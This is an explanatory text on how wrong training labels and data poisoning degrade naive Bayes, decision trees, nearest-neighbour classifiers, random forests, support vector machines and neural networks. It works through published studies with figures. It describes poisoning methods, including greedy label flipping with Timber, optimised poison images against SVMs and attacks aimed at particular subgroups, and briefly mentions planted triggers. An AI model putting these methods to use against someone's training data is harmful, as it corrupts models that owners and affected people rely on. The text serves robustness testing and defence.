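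In *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty*, Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues (2022) measure this kind of change with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of predictions always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. They added noise to the test inputs, but a tester can use the same measure to compare a clean classifier with a corrupted one. The spam filter that fell from 188 correct messages to 180 has an RLA of 0.043 whether it newly misclassified eight messages and corrected none, or newly misclassified 12 and corrected four. If the clean and corrupted filters each mark half the messages as spam, kappa is 0.92 in the first case and 0.84 in the second.

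RLA and ELA can both fail to show damage to a single class. In the earlier test on 800 repaid loans and 200 defaults, the classifier recognised 40 more repaid loans but 40 fewer defaults, so the overall RLA is zero. If the clean classifier had recognised 140 of the defaults, the RLA for that class alone would be 0.29. A useless classifier can also have a better ELA than a useful one. A classifier that labels every loan "repaid" has an accuracy of 80% with or without label errors, so its ELA is 0.250. One that finds some of the defaults and falls from 82% to 79% has an ELA of 0.256, so it scores worse on both measures.

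Even a breakdown of accuracy by class doesn't show whether the classifier is wrong about a particular person. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, call this a "lottery of mistakes". In one of their examples, a disease affects 10% of patients and a test misses a tenth of those cases. Only 1% of patients have a wrong result, but nobody knows which ones, so all 91% who tested negative have some reason to doubt their result. Nagaraj and colleagues estimate each person's risk by generating many plausible sets of label errors, undoing each set in a copy of the data and training a new model on each corrected copy. They then count how often a new model's prediction for that person differs from the corrected label. They have to assume how often labels are wrong and for whom.

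## Naive Bayes, decision trees and random forests

Naive Bayes, decision trees and random forests all learn by summarising groups of labelled examples, but the groups differ greatly in size. Naive Bayes averages over a whole class, so a few random errors barely change the averages. A decision tree may base a prediction on only two or three training examples, and one wrong label among them can change the prediction. A random forest combines the votes of many such trees to correct their individual mistakes.

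### How wrong labels move naive Bayes

The word-counting spam filter used features that are either present or absent. For numerical features, programmers often use Gaussian naive Bayes. It assumes that each feature follows a bell-shaped normal curve within each class, and estimates the curve's mean and variance (a measure of spread) from the examples with that label.

Suppose a classifier uses one feature to separate two equally common classes. The feature is normally distributed in each class with a variance of 1, and its mean is −1 in the lower class and +1 in the upper class. The two density curves cross at 0, so the classifier puts its boundary there and gets 84.1% of new cases right.

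If a random 20% of each class gets the wrong label, the examples labelled "upper" are 80% upper and 20% lower, so their mean is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The mean of those labelled "lower" moves to −0.6. The variance of each group rises to 1.64 because it now mixes two classes. But the curves still cross at 0, so the classifier makes the same decisions as before, with less confidence. For a case at +1, it gives the upper class a probability of 68% instead of 88%.

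One-sided errors have a different effect. If 20% of the upper class is labelled "lower" and no other label changes, the examples still labelled "upper" keep their mean of +1 but make up 40% of the training set. The other 60% contains one mislabelled example for every five correct ones, which gives it a mean of −0.67 and a variance of 1.56. The boundary lies where the two curves, each multiplied by its class's share of the labels, have the same height. That point is now about 0.40, because "lower" is now the more common label and its curve reaches further to the right.

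| Labels changed | Estimated means | Boundary | Accuracy | Upper cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 and +1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 20% of each class | −0.6 and +0.6 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 20% of the upper class | −0.67 and +1 | 0.40 | 82.3% | 72.6% |

Accuracy falls by less than two points, but the upper class's recall, the share of its members that the classifier labels correctly, falls by 11.5 points. The lower class's recall rises to 91.9%, which offsets most of this fall in the overall accuracy. A classifier that learned the faulty labels perfectly would move its boundary only to 0.26. Naive Bayes moves its boundary further because it fits a single normal curve to a group that is a mixture of two.

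These figures assume unlimited training data. With a small training set, random flips would also shift the boundary slightly one way or the other.

### One wrong label in a decision tree

A tree-building algorithm chooses a test by scoring how well each candidate separates the classes. One common score uses entropy, which is 0 for a group that is all one class and 1 for a group split evenly between two. The information gain of a test is the entropy of the group minus the average entropy of the two parts it creates, weighted by their sizes. The algorithm picks the test with the highest gain.

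In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) calculate how flipping one label changes this score. Their figures are consistent with a group of 11 examples, six positive and five negative. The best test sends four positives and one negative to the left, and two positives and four negatives to the right.

| Label flipped | Information gain of the test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
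| A positive on the left | 0.05 |
| The negative on the left | 0.44 |
| A positive on the right | 0.31 |
| A negative on the right | 0.07 |

Flipping one of the four positives on the left cuts the gain to 0.05, so the algorithm might now choose another test that had scored 0.10. In a group 100 times as large with the same proportions, one flip would lower the gain only from 0.165 to 0.163. As Calzavara and colleagues point out, a single flip is therefore unlikely to change the first test in a tree, which the algorithm chooses using the whole training set. It is more likely to change a test further down, where few examples remain, and the algorithm must then rebuild everything below that test.

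A flipped label can also do harm without changing any of the tree's tests. If two spam messages and one ordinary message reach the same end point, the tree labels every future message there as spam. Mislabelling one of the two spam messages as ordinary reverses that. A tree that keeps splitting until every group has only one label will often give the mislabelled example its own end point, as happened with Quinlan's overcast morning, and new cases that land there then get the wrong answer.

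Paracha and colleagues found signs of these extra branches when they reduced each of their network-security datasets to three features and measured how much each feature contributed to the tree. On BotDroid, the shares were 0.90, 0.07 and 0.02 with clean labels, and 0.61, 0.20 and 0.18 with 10% of the labels flipped. The shares also became more equal on the other three datasets. One would expect this if many of the new branches only separate wrong labels from right ones, because any feature can be used to do that.

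### Outvoting a wrong label

Pruning a tree helps because it leaves more examples at each end point, where the correct labels can outvote the wrong ones. The arithmetic is easiest to see in the nearest-neighbour classifier, where the most similar training examples vote on a new case. Suppose all of those neighbours truly belong to the new case's class, and each has a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label, independently of the others. A classifier that uses one neighbour is then wrong 20% of the time. With three neighbours, at least two must have wrong labels, which happens with probability

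3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

With five neighbours the probability is 0.058, and with 15 it is 0.004.

Paracha and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour classifiers with 3, 5, 10 and 15 neighbours. Their results on CIC-IDS-2017 make a good comparison because the clean classifiers were right more than 99% of the time, so nearly all cases must have had neighbours of the right class. The "predicted" columns below give the probability of a wrong majority at the stated error rate, with ties among ten neighbours counted as half wrong.

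| Neighbours | Clean accuracy | Points lost, 10% flipped | Predicted | Points lost, 25% flipped | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 3.4 | 2.8 | 26.1 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 21.5 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 99.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 1.7 |

With 10% of the labels wrong, the predictions are close. With 25% wrong, the losses still shrink as the number of neighbours grows, but they are much larger than predicted. The loss with three neighbours is especially odd, because a classifier using a single neighbour should lose only about 25 points when a random quarter of the labels are wrong, and a vote among three should lose less. All four losses roughly fit a label error rate of 34%, so the training data may have contained more wrong labels than Paracha and colleagues report.

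The other three datasets show the same trend. With 25% of labels flipped, going from 3 to 15 neighbours reduced the loss from 28.3 to 8.0 points on BotDroid, from 25.8 to 9.0 on CTU-13 and from 17.1 to 6.1 on UNSW-NB15. However, using 15 neighbours lowered accuracy on clean data by 0.2 to 1.3 points, because the added neighbours are less similar to the new case than the nearest three.

### Why a forest gains less from voting

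If each of 100 trees had a 20% chance of misclassifying a case, independently of the others, the majority would almost never be wrong. But the trees in a forest learn from overlapping data, so they share many of the same wrong labels. Each tree's random sample usually allows repeats, so any given example appears in about 63% of the samples.

A mislabelled example has only one vote in a nearest-neighbour vote, but in a forest it can cause most of the trees to vote wrongly. If every tree assigned a new case the label of the most similar example in its own sample, a mislabelled nearest example would win with 63% of the votes, and the forest would do no better than a single nearest neighbour. Forests avoid this partly by considering a random selection of features at each split, so different trees group the new case with different training examples.

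Statisticians express the limit with a formula. If the output of each tree has variance σ² and any two trees have a correlation of ρ, the average of B trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.3, even a million trees would leave 30% of a single tree's variance.

In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) measured how random forests respond to randomly flipped labels on four two-class datasets of molecules, Android apps, emails and eye scans. They balanced the classes first and averaged the results of five runs. Accuracy fell by 6.0 to 7.6 points with 20% of labels flipped, and by 17 to 23 points with 35% flipped.

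These losses are much larger than the drop of less than one point that Khan and Abusager found when they flipped 20% of their digit labels. The number of classes probably explains much of the difference. With two classes, every wrong label counts towards the same wrong answer, while with ten the wrong labels are spread across nine wrong answers.

Anisetti and colleagues also tried a remedy in which they split the training set into separate parts, trained a forest on each, and combined the forests' predictions by vote, so that each wrong label could affect only one forest. The table shows the accuracy on Spambase, the email dataset.

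| Labels flipped | One forest | Three forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 88.8% | 91.8% | 90.9% |
| 35% | 77.5% | 83.8% | 90.2% |

With 21 forests, accuracy hardly changes however many labels are wrong, but each forest learns from less than a twentieth of the data, so accuracy on clean labels is almost five points lower. Three forests are a better choice if the owner expects about 10% of labels to be wrong, and a single forest is better if the labels are nearly perfect.

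Damaging the features had little effect. Anisetti and colleagues set values to zero, replaced them with values typical of the other class, or moved them outside their normal range. A single forest lost 0.4 points on average. However, they damaged at most 35% of the features in 35% of the rows, or about 12% of all values. Setting values to zero also changes little when most are zero already, as in the email and Android datasets. Their results therefore don't show that a forest tolerates feature errors better than label errors at the same rate.

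### Chosen errors and proofs

Random flips give only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. To find more harmful flips, Calzavara and colleagues start from a simple but slow method. The attacker flips one label, retrains the model, records its accuracy and restores the label, then does the same for every other example. The attacker keeps the most harmful flip and repeats the process until the allowed number of flips is reached. With 5,000 examples and 500 flips, this could mean building 2.5 million trees.

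Their program, Timber, finds the same flips with less computation. It calculates in advance which flips would change each test, and rebuilds only the part of the tree below the first test that changes. Attacking a forest trained on Spambase took about three hours instead of seven. A faster version, which accepts the first harmful flip it finds, took 15 minutes.

Flipping 10% of the training labels with Timber reduced the forest's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.70 on Spambase, 0.98 to 0.58 on a wine dataset, 0.97 to 0.72 on a breast cancer dataset and 0.88 to 0.39 on Musk2, the molecules dataset. Calzavara and colleagues also tried flipping labels at random but left out those results because random flips did so little damage at these rates.

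Part of the effect probably comes from class balance. Timber flipped labels only in the positive class, and musks make up 15% of the molecules in Musk2. If musks are the positive class, flipping 10% of all labels mislabels about two thirds of the musks. An ideal classifier trained on such data would stop recognising musks even if the attacker had chosen the flipped labels at random. The forests were also more vulnerable than usual because they had at most 15 trees, and each tree learned from all the training examples, including every wrong label.

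Two defences recovered some of the loss. On Spambase, relabelling examples to match their neighbours raised the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.78. Training many forests on small subsets and taking a vote raised it to 0.86. Across the four datasets and both versions of the attack, the defended forests still scored 0.16 to 0.17 below the clean ones on average.

Failing to find a harmful change doesn't prove that none exists. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) describes Antidote, a program that can sometimes prove that there is none. Suppose an attacker may have added up to n unknown rows to the training set. Antidote tries to show that leaving out any set of up to n rows before training would not change the tree's answer for a particular input.

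A small example in the Antidote paper has 13 points, each with one number and a colour. The best test for splitting them is whether the number is at most 10. Nine points pass, seven white and two black, and the other four are all black. A new point with the value 5 is therefore labelled "white". Checking directly that removing up to two points could never change this label would require training 92 trees. Antidote instead calculates ranges that cover every possible removal. Whichever points are removed, the same test remains one of the best, and the share of white points among those that pass it stays between 5/7 and 1, so the label is always "white".

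Antidote proved in 90 seconds that removing any 192 training examples would not change the prediction for one image of a handwritten 7. Checking this directly would have meant training on about 10⁴³² datasets.

Each proof covers only one input, so it doesn't measure the tree's overall accuracy. The ranges are wider than necessary, so Antidote fails to prove some safe answers safe. The guarantee also suits planted rows better than mislabelled ones. It shows that the answer would be the same without the bad rows, but the owner of a mislabelled dataset wants to know what the answer would be with the labels corrected.

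### Comparing naive Bayes and trees with other learners

In the best-known comparison of these methods, *A study of the effect of different types of noise*, Nettleton, Orriols-Puig and Fornells (2010) tested Gaussian naive Bayes, the C4.5 decision tree, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear support vector machine. They expected naive Bayes and C4.5 to cope best with errors, because the other two rely more on individual examples.

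They used 13 two-class datasets from only seven sources. For example, they turned the Iris data into three datasets by separating each species in turn from the other two. To create label errors, they relabelled 10% or 50% of the larger class and left the smaller class alone. The table gives the average accuracy, with the geometric mean of the two classes' recalls in brackets. This mean is the square root of the product of the two recalls, so it is zero if the classifier misses one class entirely.

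| | Clean | 10% of larger class relabelled | 50% of larger class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 90.1 (77.9) | 86.9 (76.3) | 68.2 (67.6) |
| Decision tree | 89.3 (80.2) | 89.1 (80.2) | 54.0 (47.0) |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.8 (82.0) | 86.2 (79.2) | 60.5 (63.8) |
| Support vector machine | 87.2 (60.6) | 86.6 (65.8) | 39.4 (17.4) |

Nettleton and colleagues conclude that naive Bayes is the most robust of the four methods and the support vector machine the least. The 10% results offer little support for this, since the tree lost the least accuracy and the methods' rankings did not differ significantly. At 50%, the support vector machine came last on all 13 datasets. Naive Bayes had the highest average accuracy, but the nearest-neighbour classifier had a slightly better average rank.

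The scores in the 50% column need to be read with the class sizes in mind. On average, the larger class makes up 70% of a dataset, so a classifier that always predicts it would score 70%, slightly more than naive Bayes. After half of that class has been relabelled, an ideal classifier would predict the smaller class almost every time, as in the earlier example with 150 training cases, and score about 30%. The support vector machine's 39.4% therefore suggests that it learned the faulty labels fairly well. The same errors make about 35% of the labels wrong, so they should lower a one-neighbour classifier's score by up to 35 points. Its score fell by 30.

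Naive Bayes did better than a classifier that had learned the faulty labels perfectly, and its geometric mean of 67.6 shows that it still distinguished the classes. On wbcd, a dataset with nine features, its geometric mean fell only from 96.7 to 96.3, while the support vector machine's fell from 96.7 to 28.9.

The likely reason is that naive Bayes makes a mistake that happens to help. Suppose the larger class has a mean of −1 on every feature and the smaller class a mean of +1, all with a variance of 1, and the larger class is twice the size. Relabelling half of the larger class makes the group labelled "smaller" an even mixture of the two classes, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 on each feature. At −1, the value for a typical member of the larger class, the curve for the "larger" label is 1.8 times as high as the curve for the "smaller" label. But the "larger" label is now half as common,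 so with one feature naive Bayes narrowly picks the wrong class.

With nine such features, naive Bayes multiplies nine of these ratios, which gives about 215. Halving this gives odds of more than 100 to 1 in favour of the right class. The labels support only even odds, because half of such examples carry each label. Naive Bayes exaggerates the evidence because it treats the nine features as independent, when within the mixed group all nine tend to be low together or high together.

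The support vector machine also fitted the data poorly before any labels were changed. On three of the 13 datasets its geometric mean was zero, meaning it never correctly identified an example of one of the classes. Relabelling 10% of the larger class raised its average geometric mean from 60.6 to 65.8, apparently because the errors made it predict the smaller class more often. On the bpa dataset, the score rose from 0 to 51.6. A support vector machine with better settings might have responded quite differently.

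Nettleton and colleagues also tested feature errors, replacing 10% or 50% of each feature's values with random ones from the same range. Replacing 50% in the training data only lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for naive Bayes, 2.4 for the support vector machine, 3.0 for the tree and 8.5 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Replacing 50% in the test data only lowered it by 10 to 17 points. They conclude that errors in training data cause the most difficulty, but in their results for feature errors alone, accuracy fell more when the errors were in the test data.

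Naive Bayes and the tree were more accurate on unreliable test features when the training features were unreliable too. This seems to support Quinlan's advice against cleaning only the training data, but the tree's accuracy rose because it predicted the larger class more often. With half the test values replaced, also replacing half the training values raised the tree's accuracy from 73.7% to 75.7% but lowered its geometric mean from 61.4 to 46.9.

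In *Noise in Datasets*, Hasan and Chu tested the same four kinds of classifier and a random forest on ten datasets, and flipped labels at random in all classes. For most datasets they scored the classifiers by AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases. As the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 50%, the average score fell from 0.81 to 0.51 for the forest, 0.79 to 0.50 for naive Bayes, 0.76 to 0.49 for the support vector machine, 0.74 to 0.46 for the tree and 0.70 to 0.45 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. All five scores fell by similar amounts, and the order at 10% matches the paper's overall ranking, so the ranking mostly reflects how well each method did with the fewest wrong labels.

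The scores at 50% are surprisingly low. Seven of the datasets have three or more classes, so the right label should still have been the most common one for most kinds of example, and a forest should have learned something from it. Errors may also have reached the test labels, although Hasan and Chu say they kept those clean. AUC does not depend on a classifier's cutoff, so it would miss much of the damage in Nettleton and colleagues' study. Still, the support vector machine scored only slightly below the forest and naive Bayes, which suggests that its collapse in the earlier study was due more to one-sided errors than to a general weakness to wrong labels.

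## Support vector machines and other linear classifiers

The support vector machine did far worse relative to other methods in Nettleton and colleagues' tests than in Hasan and Chu's. Much of the disagreement arises because a wrong label's effect on the support vector machine's training loss depends on how far the example lies from the boundary.

### How a wrong label moves the boundary

A linear classifier gives each example x a score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w contains one weight per feature and b is an offset. It predicts the class +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. In a support vector machine, the edges of the gap between the classes are where the score is exactly +1 or −1. The gap is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so smaller weights give a wider gap.

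The usual "soft-margin" version chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x)),

where the sum runs over the training examples and y is each example's label. The first term favours a wide gap. The expression max(0, 1 − y f(x)) is the hinge loss. It is zero for an example on the right side of the boundary and outside the gap, and otherwise grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way. The setting C determines how much these losses count against the width of the gap.

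The best w is a weighted sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. C is also the largest weight an example can have. Examples inside the gap or on the wrong side have weight C, those on the edge have a weight between zero and C, and the rest have weight zero.

A spam filter might give a borderline spam message a score of 0.3 and a blatant one a score of 3. The table shows the effect of labelling either one as ordinary mail, before retraining changes the scores.

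| | Score | Loss with right label | Weight | Loss with wrong label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline spam | 0.3 | 0.7 | C | 1.3 | C |
| Blatant spam | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | C |

The borderline message already had the full weight C, so flipping its label reverses its pull, a change of 2C. Flipping the blatant message's label takes its pull from zero to C, so the borderline flip pushes the offset b twice as hard. But C limits only an example's weight, and the push on w also depends on the size of the features. The blatant message is ten times as far from the boundary, so if the features are measured from the boundary, its flip pushes against w five times as hard (3 × C against 0.3 × 2C).

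Correctly labelled examples far from the boundary do not counter this. If 100 blatant spam messages all score 3 and 10 of them are mislabelled, the 90 correct ones have zero weight and the 10 mislabelled ones have weight C each.

### When symmetric flips leave the best classifier unchanged

In *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014) show that a loss tolerates symmetric label flips if an example's loss with the label +1 and its loss with the label −1 add up to the same constant, K, for every score.

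Let R be a classifier's average loss on clean labels (its "risk"), and let η be the flip rate. The unflipped labels contribute (1 − η)R to the average loss on the noisy labels. Flipping a label changes a loss of L into K − L, so the flipped labels contribute η(K − R). The total is

(1 − η)R + η(K − R) = (1 − 2η)R + ηK.

If η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so the classifier with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. Angluin and Laird's formula is the special case in which the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

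The hinge loss meets this condition only inside the gap, where the score is between −1 and 1 and the losses for the two labels add up to 2. At a score of 0.5, for example, the losses are 0.5 and 1.5. Outside the gap, the sum is one plus the absolute value of the score. At a score of 3, the losses are 0 and 4, which add up to 4.

Some losses meet the condition everywhere, such as the ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at 2. But the ramp loss is not convex, so training can stop at a solution that is not the best one. None of the standard convex losses meets the condition. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* proposes a non-standard convex loss that does, 1 − y f(x), which is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. It can go below zero, so it keeps falling as a correctly classified example gets further from the boundary. With this loss, the 90 correct labels in the spam example would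 outweigh the ten wrong ones.

A loss can fail the condition and still tolerate symmetric label noise. With squared error, (f(x) − y)², the losses for y = 1 and y = −1 add up to 2 + 2f(x)², which is not constant. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, prove that for a linear classifier trained with this loss, flipping labels symmetrically at rate η only multiplies all the weights and the offset by 1 − 2η, so the boundary does not move.

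For the hinge loss, Manwani and Sastry give a counterexample with three points on a line. The points at 5 and 10 are negative and the point at 11 is positive, so a boundary at 10.5 separates the classes. If 30% of the labels are flipped, minimizing the average hinge loss puts the boundary at 8, which misclassifies the point at 10.

The point at 5 causes the problem. Because 10 and 11 are close together, giving them scores of −1 and +1 requires a steep line, which gives the point at 5 a score of −11. That score is correct, but each wrong label at 5 then adds a loss of 12, and the average loss over the three points is 1.6. With the boundary at 8, the scores are −1, 0.67 and 1, and the average loss is 0.82. No line that classifies all three points correctly has an average loss below 0.84.

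Some examples may be more likely than others to have their labels flipped. Ghosh and colleagues prove that even then, a loss with a constant sum leads to the right classifier if every flip rate is below one half and, as a further condition, the best classifier has zero loss on clean labels. If the best classifier's clean loss is small but not zero, the classifier trained on noisy labels can have a clean loss up to 1/(1 − 2η) times as large, where η is now the highest flip rate for any example. This factor is five when η is 40%.

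### Two ways around the counterexample

The three-point example doesn't penalise large weights, but a real support vector machine does. Dividing the soft-margin objective by nC, where n is the number of training examples, gives the average hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = 1/(nC). A small C therefore means strong regularisation.

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* proves that a support vector machine without an offset tolerates symmetric label flips if λ is at least the square of the longest example's length. Every training example's score then lies between −1 and 1, so its hinge losses under the two possible labels always add up to 2. For 1,000 examples of length 1 or less, C would have to be 0.001 or lower.

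At that strength, w is proportional to the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label. Like naive Bayes, the classifier relies on averages over whole classes, which can be too crude. On one dataset in the paper, this kind of classifier had an error rate of 19% with clean labels, against 5% for the ordinary hinge loss. It did better only when 20% of labels were flipped, with an error rate of 19% against 21%.

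The missing offset also matters, because a support vector machine with an unpenalised offset predicts the larger class for every input when the classes are unequal in size and regularisation is very strong (a very small C). Someone using such a small C would have to set the cutoff separately.

The other way to avoid the counterexample is to use a more flexible boundary. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two examples, and it lets a support vector machine draw curved boundaries. With a Gaussian kernel, similarity fades with distance, so the score at 5 need not depend much on the scores at 10 and 11. If the machine could set each score freely, a score of +1 or −1, matching the more common label at that point, would minimise the average loss there. Symmetric flips below 50% don't change which label is more common, so the best scores would stay the same.

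Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) prove in *Classification with imperfect training labels* that the error rate of a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel approaches the best possible one as the training set grows, even if labels are flipped symmetrically at a rate below 50%. The result requires bounded features and regularisation that weakens at a suitable rate. They present it as a challenge to the view of Manwani, Sastry and Ghosh that support vector machines cope badly with wrong labels. The theorems are compatible, because the counterexample concerns linear boundaries, while the guarantee concerns flexible boundaries and an ever-larger training set.

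Cannings and colleagues also study linear discriminant analysis, which fits a normal distribution of the same shape to each class. Symmetric label flips leave the direction of its boundary unchanged but usually shift its position if the classes differ in size. In one of their examples, 90% of cases belong to a class centred at −1 and 10% to a class centred at +1. According to their formula, flipping 30% of labels moves the boundary from 1.10 to 2.02, and more data would not correct this. The error rate rises only from 7.0% to 8.6%, but the classifier recognises 16% of the smaller class instead of 46%.

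### One optimised example instead of a random one

These guarantees all assume that errors fall at random. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov measured how much more damage a single well-placed example could do. They trained linear support vector machines with C = 1 on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. They then added one mislabelled image and used a program to adjust its pixels to maximise the hinge loss on 500 other images.

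In the runs that Biggio and colleagues present, adding one optimised image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The program started from an ordinary image with the wrong label, so the first point on each error curve shows the effect of a random labelling mistake. They report that the optimised image raised the error rate significantly more than such a mistake did.

In a linear support vector machine, the limit C on an example's weight does not bound the example's effect, because the effect also grows with the size of its features. Biggio and colleagues therefore had to restrict how far the added example could move, or the search would have had no end point. With a Gaussian kernel, similarity never exceeds 1, so moving an example further away does not keep increasing its effect.

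The figures of 15% to 20% come from example runs with very small training sets, and the results varied widely when Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment. They assumed that the attacker knew all the training data, which they call generally unrealistic, and they describe their result as a worst case. They also assumed that the attacker could choose the label of the added image, which would not be possible in the many systems where a trusted person assigns the labels.

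### Which groups are easiest to affect

A change to the training data can also harm one group of cases much more than another. Jagielski and colleagues had earlier aimed random label flips at ten groups in the Adult income dataset, and the resulting drops in accuracy differed by as much as 44 percentage points. Researchers at the University of Virginia investigated the reasons in an interactive article, *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, and then in a longer paper, *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023).

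Researchers used published attack methods to add training examples until a linear support vector machine misclassified at least half of a chosen group. They measured difficulty as the number of added examples divided by the size of the clean training set. They chose half because a few unusual members had often determined the result when they required every member to be misclassified.

The first experiments used artificial data with two features and two classes. The researchers varied the distance between the classes and the share of labels assigned at random, and created ten datasets for each combination. They divided each dataset into 16 clusters and targeted the negative examples in each cluster.

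Almost every group was easy to affect where the clean classifier was inaccurate, but the difficulty varied widely where it was accurate. Groups at the edge of a class needed few added examples, while one group in the middle needed more than 800.

The best predictor of difficulty was the loss difference. To calculate it, the researchers found a classifier that misclassified the group but otherwise fitted the clean data as well as possible, then subtracted the original classifier's loss on the clean data from the new classifier's. When the group is at the edge of a class, the boundary can tilt to misclassify it and few other points. A boundary that misclassifies a group in the middle must also misclassify its neighbours, which raises the loss. The size of the group had no clear correlation with difficulty.

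For Adult, the researchers formed 4,338 groups of people earning $50,000 or less, using up to three attributes such as marital status and occupation. The clean classifier already misclassified at least half of the members in 1,602 groups, which left 2,736 to attack. It took 1,490 added examples to affect people who had never married and 281 to affect divorced craft-repair workers. The clean classifier was right about every member of both groups, so this difference could not have been predicted from its accuracy on them. The never-married group is much larger, which may explain part of the difference.

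Comparisons between groups of similar size are more informative. Among several groups that each made up 1% to 2% of the training data, groups were easier to affect when a larger share of the people with their attributes were high earners. This makes sense because the high earners' labels already pull the boundary in the attacker's direction. But difficulty still varied widely among groups for which this share was between 20% and 30%, and two groups that differed only in relationship status needed very different numbers of added examples.

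All of these counts are upper limits, since a better attack might need fewer examples. Rose and colleagues also calculated lower limits, which were often close to the counts, but the lower limits apply only to reproducing the particular classifiers that the attacks targeted. Even so, a tester at the bank could use the loss difference to decide which groups of borrowers to examine first, since calculating it doesn't require adding any false records.

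### Why studies disagree about these classifiers

The same flip rate can have very different effects on support vector machines. The table shows accuracy on clean labels before and after symmetric flips of 30%.

| Study | Data | Kernel | C | Clean | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manwani and Sastry | Iris | Linear | 1,000 | 98.7% | 83.7% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Breast cancer | Linear | Best of four, 10 to 1,000 | 96.8% | 94.3% |
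| Ghosh and colleagues | Checkerboard | Quadratic | Best of four, 10 to 1,000 | 99.6% | 81.0% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Checkerboard | Gaussian | Best of four, 10 to 1,000 | 98.9% | 93.6% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Balance | Gaussian | Best of four, 10 to 1,000 | 99.3% | 82.1% |

The two checkerboard rows use the same artificial data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the kernel. The Gaussian kernel lost 5 points, and the quadratic one, which allows only simple curves, lost almost 19. A Gaussian kernel was not enough on Balance, which has only 576 examples. The guarantee by Cannings and colleagues applies as the training set grows, so we can infer little from it about a dataset of that size.

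Neither study tried a value of C below 10. With the 150 flowers in Iris, C = 1,000 makes λ less than 0.00001, which is almost no regularisation. On the same flowers, least squares fell only from 92.7% to 90.1%, so it started well behind the support vector machine and finished ahead. A smaller C might have closed much of that gap. In their own simulations, Cannings and colleagues tuned the regularisation on the noisy labels. (Regularisation also affects how well a linear model learns a trigger, which Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analyse. The section on single examples and planted patterns returns to this, and to how few flips can change one prediction.)

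The effect of C depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 has the same effect on the boundary as multiplying C by 100, because the weights can shrink tenfold and still give the same scores. Biggio and colleagues divided their pixel values by 255 before training with C = 1. With the original values, C = 1 would have had the same effect as a C of about 65,000 on the scaled ones. The bank could make a similar change by accident if it recorded incomes in dollars instead of thousands of dollars.

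The arrangement of the classes matters too. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' artificial datasets, the classes were equal in size, but half of each class lay in a distant clump, and the clump on one side was much further away than the clump on the other. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced the accuracy of a linear support vector machine to 77.8%, while accuracy with the ramp loss stayed at 96% or more even with 40% flipped. The distant clumps probably do the same harm as the point at 5 in the three-point example. In another dataset, one class had 3,000 examples and the other 1,000. With 40% flipped, accuracy was 75.8%, barely above the 75% a classifier would get by always choosing the larger class.

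The label errors in Nettleton and colleagues' study were one-sided, so guarantees for symmetric flips don't apply to them. Ghosh and colleagues show that giving more weight to the losses of one class can correct for such errors, but only if the loss has a constant sum and the user knows the error rate in each class.

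## Neural networks

A linear classifier with only a few features can't fit wrong labels scattered at random among right ones. If a tester flips a fifth of the labels, the classifier's training accuracy drops to about 80% at best, which makes the problem visible. A large neural network can fit every label, including the wrong ones, so its training accuracy may stay near 100% while its accuracy on clean test data falls. (The perceptron that Paracha and colleagues tested is too simple to behave like this.) *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that networks trained on photographs approached 100% training accuracy even with many flipped labels, but that their final test accuracy was lower the more labels were flipped. A network's final training accuracy therefore doesn't show how much damage the flipped labels did, and its test accuracy depends on when training stops.

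### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained several networks without changing the networks' settings. The table compares the results with those for the true labels.

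| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

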